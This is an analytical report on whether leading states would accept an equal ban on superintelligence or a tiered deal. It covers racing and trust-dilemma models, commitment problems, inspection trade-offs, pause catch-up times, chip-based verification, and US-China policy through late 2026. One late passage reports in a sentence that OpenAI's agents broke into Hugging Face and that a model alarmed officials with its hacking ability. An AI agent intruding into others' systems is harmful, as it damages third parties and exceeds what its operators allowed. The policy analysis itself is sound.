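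Abraham and colleagues also let the game run for many rounds, with some chance of AGI arriving in each, so income from ordinary AI before then also matters. When AGI seems far off and countries can punish a defector by accelerating permanently, cooperation can last if both earn more before AGI arrives at the baseline pace than they would if both accelerated.

But one of the two countries always develops AGI in this game, so cooperation means building it carefully, as in Roussel and colleagues' pause. Because the countries are identical, the game can't show whether the leader or the follower would object. It explains when restraint can be stable, but gives little evidence about which kind of restraint a leader would choose.

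Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that the reasons people give for racing imply that states face a trust dilemma. Advocates of a race assume that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage. If so, a system out of control would be stronger than the army of the state that built it. Losing control would also be more likely, because a decisive lead would require capabilities to jump very quickly, and methods of control that worked on earlier systems might fail on much stronger ones. If the lead were small or gradual, rivals could catch up or interfere in time. Katzke and Futerman also warn that a rival might attack to stop the project, and that even a controlled superintelligence would give a few people power over the rest of their own country. *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America's National Security* (2025),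 an adaptation of the paper in AI Frontiers, gives the example of Congress trying to oversee an agency that is stronger than every other American institution.

In one illustration, each state gets a payoff of 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. With these payoffs, a state should hold back if it thinks there is more than a one-in-nine chance that its rival will too, so it can do so without much trust in the rival.

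They also give an example in which racing is rational. The United States thinks that building superintelligence carries a 10% risk of losing control, and that there is a 20% chance China will build it if America doesn't. It considers Chinese dominance as bad as losing control, so it builds. An agreement that reduced the chance of China building it to below 10% would reverse that decision.

Katzke and Futerman's conclusion depends on their assumption that states care above all about survival. Such a state gains little from dominating others, so it values a ban that keeps it safe almost as much as victory, and its q is close to 1. In the recalculation above, a leader with a q above 0.62 accepts the ban at any C. A state that values primacy for its own sake has a lower q, and it could hesitate to accept the ban even if it agreed with everything Katzke and Futerman say about the dangers.

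Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) reach a similar conclusion in *Against racing to AGI*. They start from a prisoner's dilemma in which mutual restraint is worth 3 to each state, a mutual race 2, racing alone 4 and holding back alone 0. They lower the value of a mutual race to 1 because of its dangers, and the value of racing alone to 3 because AGI might not bring a decisive advantage. Rivals could steal the model or sabotage the project, and the winner would have to stay in control of a system that was improving very fast. Since racing alone is then worth no more than mutual restraint, they conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy.

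That is true only in a narrow sense. If its rival holds back, a state gets 3 whether it races or not, but if its rival races, the state gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding back. Racing is never the worse choice, so a state with any doubt that its rival will hold back would still race. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn against putting much weight on the exact numbers and point out that extinction may be much worse than a rival's dominance, which would make racing less attractive. They also argue that racing makes a rival more likely to race, and that a state could instead stop its rival through deterrence or enforceable agreements. They take no position on what a state should do if its rival is certain to race.

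### Whether understanding the threat removes the incentive

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI think most of these calculations use the wrong odds. In *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, part of the online material for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they argue that no state that understood the threat would want to race. They say nobody is close to being able to control a superintelligence, so building one would be suicide, and they note that even North Korea has never used its nuclear weapons. If s is close to zero, each state loses about C in a mutual race no matter who is ahead, so a lead is worthless and any ban is better than racing.

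Yudkowsky and Soares concede that a state might take the gamble if it believed in a 95% chance of great wealth and power and a 5% chance of killing everyone. This fits the recalculation, in which the leader prefers the true ban to a race only if C is at least 3.9 with a 5% risk, or at least 22 with a 1% risk. Yet 5% is about the median estimate for extinction in the surveys that Roussel and colleagues describe, so a government could study the arguments closely and still end up near that figure. In practice, "understanding the threat" therefore has to mean agreeing with Yudkowsky and Soares about how likely disaster is.

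They expect that a coalition of convinced powers, including the United States and China, could deter a government that remained sceptical. This might work against a weaker state, but it is much less help if the sceptic is the leading AI state.

Another reply is that leaders who take superintelligence seriously enough to fear it will also see what it could do for them. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made this argument in 2024 in a passage quoted in *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma*. He expects governments that recognize the safety risk to also recognize that a few months' lag could become permanent, which would make any arms control agreement very unstable. The post mentions that Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Elon Musk of xAI have both put the chance of disaster at 10% or more, and both still lead companies that build frontier models. This shows that believing in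 a serious risk isn't enough to make someone stop alone. It doesn't prove that they would reject a ban on everyone, since people in a trust dilemma also race when they expect others to.

Both formal models also assume that the two states see the risk in the same way, and Abraham and colleagues and Roussel and colleagues each list differing beliefs as an omission. This omission is particularly awkward when a state trusts its own safety work more than its rival's. Suppose the leader thinks its own system would carry a 5% risk and the follower's a 30% risk. By the same arithmetic as before, the leader prefers a true ban to a mutual race once C reaches about 1.7, because it fears what the follower might build. But if it could stop the follower and continue alone, it would prefer that to the ban until C reached 9. Distrust of a rival's safety work is therefore a reason to restrict the rival, and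 it leads naturally to a tiered deal with only one state in the top tier, although the follower may distrust the leader's work too.

Leaders may also weigh the outcomes differently from how a state would. One reader of the LessWrong post observed that for an individual leader, superintelligence could be the difference between dying of old age and living almost forever. Roussel and colleagues point out that American presidents face elections every few years, which may favour short-term decisions that conflict with the country's long-term interest.

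Roussel and colleagues think the perceived C is rising. They cite a Reuters/Ipsos poll in which 61% of Americans said AI poses risks to humanity, the declaration on frontier AI risks that 28 countries signed at Bletchley Park in 2023, and the safety institutes that governments set up afterwards. These are signs of concern, but C depends only on how a government weighs the danger against losing to a rival, which this evidence doesn't measure. None of the governments that signed at Bletchley has stopped its companies from developing frontier AI. Their shared alarm would have to grow considerably before they agreed to a ban.

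### The risk that a tiered deal leaves in place

A tiered deal that put both the United States and China in the top tier would do little to reduce this danger. The two would still be racing each other, and the states that stopped would have been too far behind to affect the pace much. In Abraham and colleagues' game, one accelerating country is enough to expose both to the full harm. The tiered deal would therefore be worth roughly as much to the leader as a mutual race, apart from what the leader gained by keeping others out. A leader that prefers a ban to a race because it fears catastrophe should usually prefer the ban to this kind of tiered deal as well.

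The exception is a tiered deal that also makes the race safer. If common safety rules cut the risk from 15% to 7.5%, the deal would be worth about 0.68 − 0.075C to the leader, which is more than the true ban is worth if C is below 2.35. A leader with a C between 0.81 and 2.35 would then ask for tiers but still accept the ban if it couldn't get them.

Safety rules may not achieve this while both states keep developing AI. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum use a simple picture from the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in which development is safe only while a developer's ability to control its systems stays ahead of their capabilities. Tests can show when capabilities are about to overtake control, but this helps only if the developer can then stop. Neither member of the upper tier could safely stop unless the other did too, and if both stopped, they would have a ban between themselves. Doubling the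 speed of development would also halve the time safety researchers have to work with each generation of systems before the next one replaces it.

With only one state in the top tier, there would be less reason to hurry. If the risk of catastrophe fell to 5%, the leader would prefer this arrangement to the true ban until C reached 9. The follower would face certain defeat as well as a 5% chance of catastrophe, which is worse for it than the ban at every C. It would even prefer a mutual race unless C was above about 2.3. Katzke and Futerman think a nuclear-armed follower in this position might attack data centres and chip factories, gambling that the war would stay limited. The leader would have to add the risk of such an attack to the 5%.

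The risk would also return with each new generation of systems. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that the first AGI might be safe and a later one might not be. If every generation carried an independent 5% risk, the combined risk over five generations would be about 23%. Solving the control problem would not remove the other dangers they list, such as a group using an obedient AGI to seize power, or people gradually handing over so much to AI that they could no longer take it back.

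Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, finds that adding cumulative risks of this kind to a game about AGI could create conditions for cooperation that supports nonproliferation. But nonproliferation by itself only stops a technology from spreading, and the states that kept superintelligence could still destroy everyone else. States in the lower tier would suffer the full harm of a catastrophe without any chance of winning. Access to chips or better trade terms might compensate them for being poorer or weaker than the upper tier, but would not protect them from a superintelligence that an upper-tier state had lost control of.

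## Cheating, inspection and the time left to respond

A leading state that prefers an equal ban to a race may still refuse to sign one, because a government can sign and then carry on in secret, as the Soviet Union did under the Biological Weapons Convention. In the recalculation above, a leader that prefers a true ban to a race can still do better by breaking the ban while the other side keeps it, so the ban holds only if something makes cheating unattractive. The usual answer is inspection, which brings its own burdens, and an equal ban and tiered restrictions distribute these very differently.

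### The commitment problem

Two states face a commitment problem when both would gain from a deal but one of them would later have reason to break it. *War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell, 2006) takes up James Fearon's idea that this can drive governments into wars that leave both sides worse off than a settlement would have. A state that is growing stronger can offer its rival generous terms today, but nothing will hold it to those terms once it could win a war. The rival foresees this and may attack while it still has the advantage.

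Attacking is costly too, so a small shift in power isn't enough to cause a war. If war destroys a share d of whatever the two sides are fighting over, and waiting would raise the growing state's chance of victory by r, then bargaining between patient governments breaks down when

r(1 − d) > d

If war would destroy a fifth of the prize, r has to exceed 0.25. A shift of 10 percentage points therefore leaves room for a settlement, but a shift of 30 does not. Powell finds much the same limit when two sides bargain over something that is itself a source of power, such as the Golan Heights. A state can give up such ground in small pieces without war, but a single concession that sharply changes each side's chance of winning can start one.

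Under an equal ban, China might slowly close the gap in ordinary AI, which would shift power gradually and let Washington adjust. But if China secretly built superintelligence, power might shift all at once. American leaders would probably judge the ban mainly by this second possibility, and Chinese leaders would fear the same of the United States.

A tiered deal that let only the United States continue would openly produce the large shift in power. Beijing would have to rely on unenforceable American promises about how the United States would behave once it had superintelligence. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, a post on LessWrong, argues that commitment problems create a significant risk of pre-emptive war as one state approaches superintelligence. The commitment problem is therefore a reason to distrust any agreement on superintelligence. It counts against equal bans in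 particular only because of what the leading states would have to do to solve it.

### Why a lasting deal is harder to negotiate

States have to agree on terms before they can worry about cheating. Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* argues that ways of verifying a nuclear weapons deal matter only once both sides are seriously open to one.

Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, describes cooperating states as first bargaining over which deal to adopt and then enforcing it. Earlier theorists had argued that states cooperate more easily when they expect to interact for a long time, because each can punish the other for cheating. Fearon accepts this for enforcement but finds that the same expectation makes bargaining harder. The longer a deal will last, the more a slightly better version is worth, so each side holds out for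 the version it prefers.

Fearon's main example is the early Cold War. American officials complained that they couldn't verify disarmament because the Soviets refused inspectors, but several of them also thought the United States was doing well in the arms race. In 1955, Secretary of State John Foster Dulles wrote that the Soviet economy couldn't match American military output indefinitely, and that the United States shouldn't give up the resulting bargaining power for little in return. Fearon admits that he can offer only broad comparisons, since a government's patience is hard to measure.

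A ban on superintelligence would have to last for decades, so by this argument states would bargain especially hard over it. A leading state might insist on tiers for years even if it would accept an equal ban in the end. But holding out would be riskier than it was for Dulles, because both sides would keep moving towards superintelligence in the meantime. A government that sees a real chance of catastrophe each year has less to gain from waiting. A short-term agreement would make the bargaining easier, though each side would have less to lose by cheating on it.

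### What inspectors learn

In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) ask why states so often refuse the inspections that would let them stop arming. In their model, one state could arm secretly and the other monitors it. A deal is workable only if monitoring is thorough enough to deter cheating but doesn't give the monitoring state so much useful military information that it would rather exploit the information than keep the deal. If deterring cheating requires more openness than this limit allows, no deal is possible.

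Without the second requirement, a deal would always be possible, however great the temptation to cheat, because the monitored state could accept enough inspection to make cheating unnoticed impossible. Another commitment problem prevents this, since the inspecting side can't credibly promise to ignore what it learns.

Iraq had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996, but it still obstructed the most intrusive inspections because its government thought the United States would use them to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections that might have exposed its military weaknesses, while France wouldn't accept limits without them. The great powers were most successful at limiting large warships, which their spies could count. Fearon quotes Nikita Khrushchev telling the American diplomat Averell Harriman, about inspectors, "You can't stop the mouse from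 going for the cheese." The superpowers did ban nuclear tests in the atmosphere in 1963 and limit missiles in 1972, when each could check the other's compliance from outside its territory.

A satellite can find a large data centre, but it can't show what the chips inside are computing. A ban on superintelligence would therefore need inspectors or monitoring devices on site. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) compares 24 military technologies by how easily outsiders can tell military from civilian use and by how widely armed forces and the civilian economy use them. States almost never reached agreement on technologies that are widely used and whose military and civilian uses are hard to tell apart, such as drones and cyber weapons. Military and civilian nuclear work are also hard to tell apart, but nuclear technology has few uses, so inspectors learn little about a state's other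 activities.

AI looks closer to cyber weapons, because the same data centre can serve banks, hospitals and intelligence agencies. But training the largest models is a much narrower activity, so inspectors who only had to check for that might need access to relatively few sites. Coe and Vaynman make a similar distinction between producing fissile material, which takes a few large plants, and turning it into weapons, which could happen at many military bases.

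They also expect inspection to be less threatening in a country with a free press where private companies own the sites. By that standard, the United States should find inspection easier to accept than China would. But American laboratories have the knowledge that the follower most wants. An inspector who learned how a company had trained its best model could help a rival catch up, so inspection might shrink the leader's lead even if nobody cheated.

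### Whose laboratories open

An equal ban would send inspectors into the leaders' own data centres and laboratories, while a tiered deal would mostly inspect other countries.

The NPT imposes very different inspection duties on nuclear and non-nuclear states. Article III requires every non-nuclear-weapon state to accept safeguards, meaning inspections and accounting by the International Atomic Energy Agency, on all its nuclear material in peaceful use. The five recognized nuclear powers have no such duty. Each has instead voluntarily offered a list of civilian facilities from which the agency may choose some to inspect, and these lists exclude weapons sites.

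An AI treaty on this pattern could let inspectors into data centres in France or the United Arab Emirates while OpenAI and DeepSeek kept their most sensitive work closed to them. Even a government that cared little about relative gains could find this very attractive.

### How long a paused leader stays ahead

In *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), Texas A&M University economist Gan estimates how much time a state would have to respond if its rival broke an agreed pause. The paper models a leader and a follower that stop frontier development but continue safety research, as they would under the AI Futures Project's Plan A.

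The follower starts six months behind but needs 12 months to catch a leader that has halted. It advances through its own research and through diffusion, which is what it learns from the leader. Diffusion closes about 10.6% of the remaining gap each month and at first accounts for 81% of the follower's progress. As the gap narrows there is less left to copy, and the follower has to rely on its own slower research. If that research ran at a constant speed, the catch-up time would be

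T = ln(1 + u)/δ

where δ is the share of the gap that diffusion closes each month, and u is the ratio of diffusion to the follower's own research at the moment the leader stops. A follower six months behind takes 12 months to catch up if u is about 3.9.

Gan takes the six-month and 12-month figures from the AI Futures Project and calculates the amount of copying they imply. The 81% therefore follows from two judgements by forecasters, and nobody has measured it.

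The 12-month figure also applies only if the follower cheats at the start of the pause. Computing power keeps growing, doubling every six months in the model, so a follower that cheats later starts from the same capability with more chips. It would need 8.61 months to catch the leader if it cheated after one year, and 5.74 months after two. The gap between the two countries' AI models would look the same throughout the pause, so it would be a poor guide to how much time the leader had left.

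### When inspection costs more than the deal is worth

When states have less time to respond, inspectors have to find cheating sooner. In Gan's example, mutual restraint is worth 2.5 to each state, a successful secret breakout 3.2, an open race 1.0, and waiting while the rival advances 0.6. Inspectors discover a secret programme at an average rate of m times a month. If the response window, the period in which a discovery still comes in time, lasts w months, the chance of a timely discovery is 1 − e^(−mw). After a timely discovery, the other state resumes development, and the cheating state gets the open-race value of 1.0.

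Cheating stops being worthwhile when

m ≥ ln(2.2/1.5)/w ≈ 0.383/w

where 2.2 is what a successful breakout adds to the value of a race and 1.5 is what cooperation adds. But each state also pays 27m for the inspections, and it won't pay more than the 1.5 it gains from cooperation. So m can be at most 1.5/27, or about 0.056. The two conditions can both hold only if w is at least 6.89 months, which Gan calls the critical window. The follower's catch-up time falls below this after 18.9 months, and from then on the inspections needed to deter cheating cost more than the agreement is worth.

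Other assumptions move the date considerably:

| Case | Catch-up time needed | Agreement can last until |
|---|---|---|
| Main example | 6.89 months | Month 18.9 |
| Both states do the same verified safety research | 5.44 months | Month 25.5 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 3.45 months | Month 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | 13.79 months | It can't start |
| Leader needs two months to restart | 8.89 months | Month 10.9 |
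| Computing power doubles every three months | 6.89 months | Month 10.9 |

Matched safety research helps because it makes cooperation safer, and so more valuable, without making a breakout more rewarding. If monitoring costs half as much, month 31.8 is only the point where the model stops applying, because the pause is due to end at month 36 and a follower that started cheating after month 31.8 wouldn't catch up before the leader resumed.

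These agreements deter cheating less firmly than a government might expect. At the start of the pause, a 32% chance of finding a secret programme in time is enough to make cheating unprofitable on average, but a state that cheated anyway would succeed 68% of the time. By Gan's formula, cutting that to 10% would require an inspection level m of about 0.19, more than three times what either state would pay for. A leading state that thought a single breakout could mean permanent defeat would probably find the affordable level of inspection far too low.

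### Near-equal rivals

The more alike the two states are, the less time each has to respond. A follower that is six months behind but has as much computing power as the leader would catch up in 4.4 months instead of 12. Deterring it takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring, and the agreement can't start unless monitoring becomes cheaper, though halving the cost is enough.

If the two states are equal in capability as well, whichever one breaks out takes the lead immediately. Whether the agreement can start, and how long it can last, then depends on how large a lead must be to be decisive. If a decisive lead takes 12 months' worth of full-speed progress, the agreement can last until month 12.4, but if six months' worth is enough, the agreement can't start.

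A low common ceiling would let the follower catch up with the leader, which makes the agreement end sooner in Gan's model. A freeze preserves the gap, and therefore some time to respond, so it may be easier to enforce. But the terms can favour the leader only to a limited extent. In the main example, each state expects half of the control in an open race. If the leader expects 55%, the follower gains less from cooperating and the agreement lasts only until month 10.8. At 60%, it lasts until month 2.9.

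### How far to trust the dates

Gan describes the calibration as illustrative and says that no evidence guides the values the two states place on survival and control, so month 18.9 is not a forecast. The result that the response window shrinks as computing power grows is more reliable, because it needs far fewer assumptions. The window would stop shrinking if the treaty also stopped the growth in computing power.

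Another assumption in the model is that a temporary lead is valuable in itself. If the follower cheats from the first day and the leader waits out all 36 months, the follower overtakes the frozen leader. But the leader is still first to reach AI better than the top human experts, at month 39.6. Someone who thinks only that final milestone matters could regard the follower's breakout as a failure.

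Fear of catastrophe makes a ban more attractive but weakens the most obvious punishment for breaking it, which is to resume the race. Gan also runs the game with the higher risks from the underlying scenario, in which a race carries an 80% chance of catastrophe and a full 36-month pause carries a 2.3% chance. At first, the leader would rather keep waiting than resume such a dangerous race, so its threat to resume is not believable and no amount of inspection deters the follower. The threat becomes believable after 6.1 months, once safety research has made racing less deadly, and the agreement can then last until month 10.4. States that fear catastrophe this much would need another punishment, such as sanctions or the attacks on illegal facilities that the MIRI draft allows.

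The model's monitoring cost covers only resources, so it leaves out the harm that transparency could do to the leader's security. A rough way to include that harm is to raise the monitoring cost. By Gan's formulas, the agreement can't start if this cost rises from 27 to more than about 47. So if the harm from opening its laboratories to a rival were three-quarters as large as the cost of inspections, the leader would refuse the pause from the outset, even though it gained from restraint.

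### Chips that report on themselves

Better technology might let a state prove its compliance while revealing less. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) proposes adding a secure processor to AI chips, which could make it possible to verify what a chip has done and what it will do. Inspectors could then rely more on information from the chips and spend less time inside the laboratories.

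Both sides would have to trust the processor, and each would suspect the other of hiding a back door in it. Aarne and Petrie suggest fitting each chip with two processors, one from each bloc, and locking the chip if the processors disagree. They also want inspectors to test a random sample of finished devices. If 1,000 devices were compromised, testing one in every thousand devices would give inspectors a 63% chance of catching at least one. States would still have to register their older chips, which lack the processor.

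An agreement is most stable when the first state to break it gains the least, so secure chips help an equal ban more than a tiered deal. To train a forbidden model, a state would have to compromise many chips, but Aarne and Petrie think that extracting a powerful model may require compromising only one. If an equal ban held, there would be no such model to steal, but under a tiered deal the upper tier would keep producing them, and one theft could undo years of restraint by everyone else.

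The test is useful only for comparing agreements that remove about the same amount of danger. An agreement that forbids nothing would pass, because a defector would gain no advantage.

### Cheating inside the upper tier

A tiered deal makes some inspection easier. The states in the lower tier are further behind and have fewer chips, so the leaders would have longer to respond to a breakout. Gan calculates that, without diffusion, an agreement with a follower that has as much computing power as the leader can start only if the follower is at least 11.6 months behind. If the follower has a quarter of the leader's computing power, a lag of 4.9 months is enough. Inspection would therefore work best on the states least able to build superintelligence. But those states would have to expose their facilities without seeing inside anyone else's, which is a good reason to refuse, by Coe and Vaynman's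 argument.

If the upper tier has no rules of its own, neither the United States nor China has to open its laboratories, but the race between them continues. If they agree on safety rules to make the race less dangerous, each has to check that the other follows them. The conflict between transparency and security then returns, and these are the two countries with the most to hide and the least time to respond. The nuclear powers have faced this problem despite their recognized status. A year after invading Ukraine, Russia suspended its participation in the transparency process of New START, its nuclear arms treaty with the United States, as the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *The Future of Nuclear Arms Control* recounts.

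An upper tier without rules protects the leader from being the only one to stop. The value of this protection depends on how likely the leader thinks China is to cheat and how bad it would be to fall behind. Suppose the leader itself would keep an equal ban and values a two-state upper tier the same as an open race. With Gan's payoffs, and leaving out the cost of monitoring, the leader should prefer the ban if it sees more than about a 21% chance that China will comply. But in those payoffs, waiting while a rival advances is only a little worse than racing. If the leader valued that outcome at −5 instead of 0.6, it would need to be at least 80% confident that China would comply to prefer the ban.

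## What the United States, China and other frontier states have said and done

Nobody has offered any government a choice between an equal ban on superintelligence and a tiered restriction. The record up to December 2026 consists of export rules, speeches and a few narrow understandings between Washington and Beijing. These show how much the two governments care about their relative position and whether they want any limits on AI, but they are only indirect evidence of which treaty either would sign.

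By September 2026, the Trump administration was calling all artificial intelligence "super intelligence", or SI. An American official who opposes controls on SI in statements from late 2026 therefore usually means AI in general, and may never have considered a ban that applied only to systems far beyond human ability.

### Chip controls

Since 2022, the United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China and other countries under American arms embargoes. In January 2025, the outgoing Biden administration issued a much broader rule, the AI Diffusion Framework. *Your Cloud Just Became A Border Crossing* (2026), by the law firm Buchanan Ingersoll & Rooney, explains that the rule required a licence to export these chips to any country, on terms that depended on the destination, the amount of computing power and the buyer's security. Under its three tiers, close allies would have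 faced few limits, most other countries would have faced caps, and China and other embargoed states would have received almost no chips.

The US AI diffusion framework came closer than any other government measure to writing worldwide tiers for AI into law. But it was a trade rule that the United States imposed alone, and it didn't limit what American companies could train at home. The Trump administration withdrew it in May 2025 and took 18 months to produce a replacement. During that time, according to The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), Chinese companies couldn't lawfully buy the most advanced chips but could apparently rent time on them in other countries. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the world's largest importers of AI chips.

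In November 2026, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security moved to stop this with a new rule. *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (The National Law Review, 2026) explains that the rule requires a licence to supply chips to any data centre that gives a company headquartered in China or another embargoed country more than 12 million units of "total processing performance". That is roughly the power of 760 H100 chips. The rule can also apply to chips already abroad if a data centre starts renting them to such a company. Certain exports to Brazil and the four Southeast Asian countries now need a licence too, and the rule formally abolished the Diffusion Framework.

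The Bureau of Industry and Security's press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), attributes the rule's text to the Treasury and the National Security Council. The law firm WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) interprets this unusual credit as a sign that agencies disagreed about whether to issue the rule at all. Agencies within the American government seem to differ in how sensitive they are to relative gains, whereas models of a leading state give it a single sensitivity.

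China can still buy Nvidia's H200, a chip one step below the best, under licence. NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower* reports that Trump has been open to these sales but that Beijing has avoided the chip to develop its own industry. By September, his administration had held off on harsher measures against chip smuggling in Southeast Asia and sanctions on Chinese companies that copied American models. One reason is that China could respond by restricting exports of rare earths, which American manufacturers need for missiles and drones.

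These controls have gaps, but they let the United States hold back its main rival without negotiating with anyone or stopping its own companies. Because it already gets some of the benefits of being the only state in the upper tier, it has less reason to sign either a tiered treaty or an equal ban.

### What American leaders say about the lead

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has been the most explicit about keeping the American lead. In a clip in Brookings' June podcast *Are the US and China really in an AI “race”?* (2026), he says that China is "trailing substantially" and that the United States wants to stay in front. *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’* (Frudd, 2026) reports that he told CNBC on 20 November, "We must stay ahead." He argued that attackers were using dangerous Chinese models and that America's best defence was for its own laboratories to remain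 at the frontier. On this view, the lead protects the United States, so giving it up would be a loss even if China gained nothing else.

Trump made a similar connection in September, when he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). At the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in Shenzhen on 19 November, he rejected "any form of globalist regulation" and said his government would not allow anything that stifled SI. *US opposes ‘globalist regulation’ of AI, Trump tells APEC summit in China* (News, 2026) also quotes him calling the technology "almost completely good", with "some bad elements" that needed careful management.

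He sounded more flexible right after the summit. As Frudd reports, he told Fox News that he and Chinese President Xi Jinping both wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes", provided they didn't destroy "trillions of dollars of value". At the White House on 20 November he announced "joint guardrails" with China, but also told reporters that "whoever wins SI wins".

The last remark is close to a winner-takes-all view, the belief that makes a state most sensitive to relative gains. But none of these statements favours a tiered treaty over an equal one. A tiered treaty run by an international agency would also be "globalist regulation", and nobody in the administration has proposed one. The statements are better evidence for the refusal claim, that the United States would prefer no agreement to an equal ban, though public refusals before negotiations are weak evidence.

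### Beijing's suspicion of American limits

American officials first warned China in detail about runaway AI at talks in Switzerland in 2024. According to four people who attended, the Chinese delegation dismissed the danger as academic and turned the discussion to export controls. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security advisor, told the Los Angeles Times in May 2026 that Beijing "naturally" regards any American proposal to limit a capability as "a trap". The suspicion is understandable, because the United States was already restricting China's chip supply and a limit on training would have added another restriction.

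Sullivan also thought that Chinese leaders saw loss of control as abstract because they cared less than Americans about artificial general intelligence (AGI). Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution makes the same point in the podcast, calling China "AI-pilled but not AGI-pilled". Its government wants AI in factories, hospitals and public services, and mostly leaves talk of AI surpassing humans to a few company founders.

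Daniel Remler, who took part in the 2024 talks for the State Department, doubts this account. He told the Los Angeles Times that China's position behind the United States is not a strategic choice, since the heads of its top laboratories complain openly about lacking computing power. The newspaper also describes American concern that China will use its position to demand concessions, as many in Washington think it did when it joined the World Trade Organization.

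If Beijing really thinks superintelligence is far off, it should see little to lose in a ban, which would restrict a country that is pursuing superintelligence when China isn't. It would fear the enforcement, because inspectors in its data centres and limits on chips could hold back the ordinary AI it does want. If Remler is right and China is trying to catch up, it would give up more, but it would still gain from stopping an opponent with far more computing power. In either case, Beijing's suspicion seems to be mainly about who writes the limits and whom they would hold back.

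Official Chinese texts are consistent with this. In talks at the White House on 24 September 2026, Xi told Trump that both countries had strong AI capabilities and should "draw on each other's strengths, not guard against each other", according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *President Xi Jinping Holds Talks with U.S. President Donald J. Trump* (2026). The second half of that phrase is probably a criticism of the chip controls. He also said that AI must stay under human control and the two sides should jointly prevent its misuse. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports that he again called for AI to remain "always" under human control in Shenzhen on 19 November. China's foreign and commerce ministries had just objected to the new American chip rule.

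"Human control" could support almost any policy. It can justify a ban for people who think nobody can control a superintelligence, or careful development for those who think engineers can solve that problem. In these remarks Xi neither set nor asked for a limit on how capable AI may become.

Beijing's objection to a lower tier is much clearer. KPBS's *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026) describes an essay in which a senior Chinese security official accused "certain nations" of using their advantage in AI to hinder innovation elsewhere. The Commerce Ministry accused the United States of seeking a "monopoly of the AI industry". Xi has called for a governance framework among developing countries and presented China as a pioneer of open-source AI. This appeals to the states that a tiered treaty would leave at the bottom, so joining the United States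 in an exclusive upper tier would be awkward for Beijing. It might still do so, since governments have abandoned more sincere commitments before.

In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, the American legal scholar Salib (2026) argues that China will not accept any deal to slow AI that leaves it permanently in second place. He thinks the United States would have to threaten to sharply restrict trade to get a mutual agreement. If he is right about China, a freeze that applied the same rules to both countries would have the same problem as an upper tier with only one state, because it would keep China in second place.

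### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

In November 2024, the United States and China agreed in Peru to keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons. Sullivan called this "a breaking of the seal" and urged Trump's incoming team to continue the talks, but found them uninterested. That changed in the spring of 2026, when Anthropic's Mythos model alarmed officials in both capitals with its unprecedented ability to break into computer systems.

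After Xi's visit to Washington in September, the two governments also announced that they had created a dialogue to "exchange views on risks and benefits", with the next exchange due in November, and had agreed to establish a channel for communicating about AI incidents. They described these steps in separate documents with nearly identical wording. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes a White House fact sheet that refers to "SI" and a Chinese State Council text that refers to "AI".

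Most of what the channel needed to work was not yet in place. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that each government would first have to require its own companies to report serious incidents, and that the two would then have to agree on when to notify each other. He gave the example of an AI agent breaking into websites in the other country. OpenAI's agents had already broken into the AI platform Hugging Face that summer.

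Before the November meeting, Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. Afterwards, he announced that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. As VOA notes, no written statement from the talks includes this agreement. The Chinese account in Global Times mentions human control of AI in general, but not military decisions. No public text establishes what counts as involvement or which decisions are covered.

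None of these agreements restricts the development of AI, so either country could train a system of any size without breaking them. Bessent said the military understanding had "nothing to do with competition", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. Grieco's theory would predict roughly this pattern, in which rivals cooperate where neither gains an advantage over the other. But other theories also fit the pattern, because cautious governments usually begin with easy subjects.

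Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks the September results may already be close to the most the US-China relationship allows. At a panel discussion reported by VOA, he said the United States is ahead but China is close enough to believe it can catch up, which complicates any cooperation. An American lead of several years might make a deal easier if Beijing then saw a limit as its only way to avoid falling further behind.

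### Britain, France and the American partners

The other states with advanced developers have said much less about limits. On 15 November 2026, Britain joined the United States and eight other countries in a declaration on protecting sensitive technology and securing supply chains for AI. ANI's *Trump Opposes Global Superintelligence Regulations at APEC Meeting* lists the others as Australia, India, Israel, Japan, South Korea, Qatar, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates. The group resembles the partnership at the top of Belfield's proposal, but its members have promised to protect the technology rather than limit it.

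France is not on that list. At the AI summit it hosted in Paris in February 2025, France signed a declaration on inclusive and sustainable AI along with China and dozens of other countries. Britain and the United States declined to sign. The declaration did not restrict superintelligence either. Neither Britain nor France appears to have taken a public position on whether a future ban should treat all states equally.

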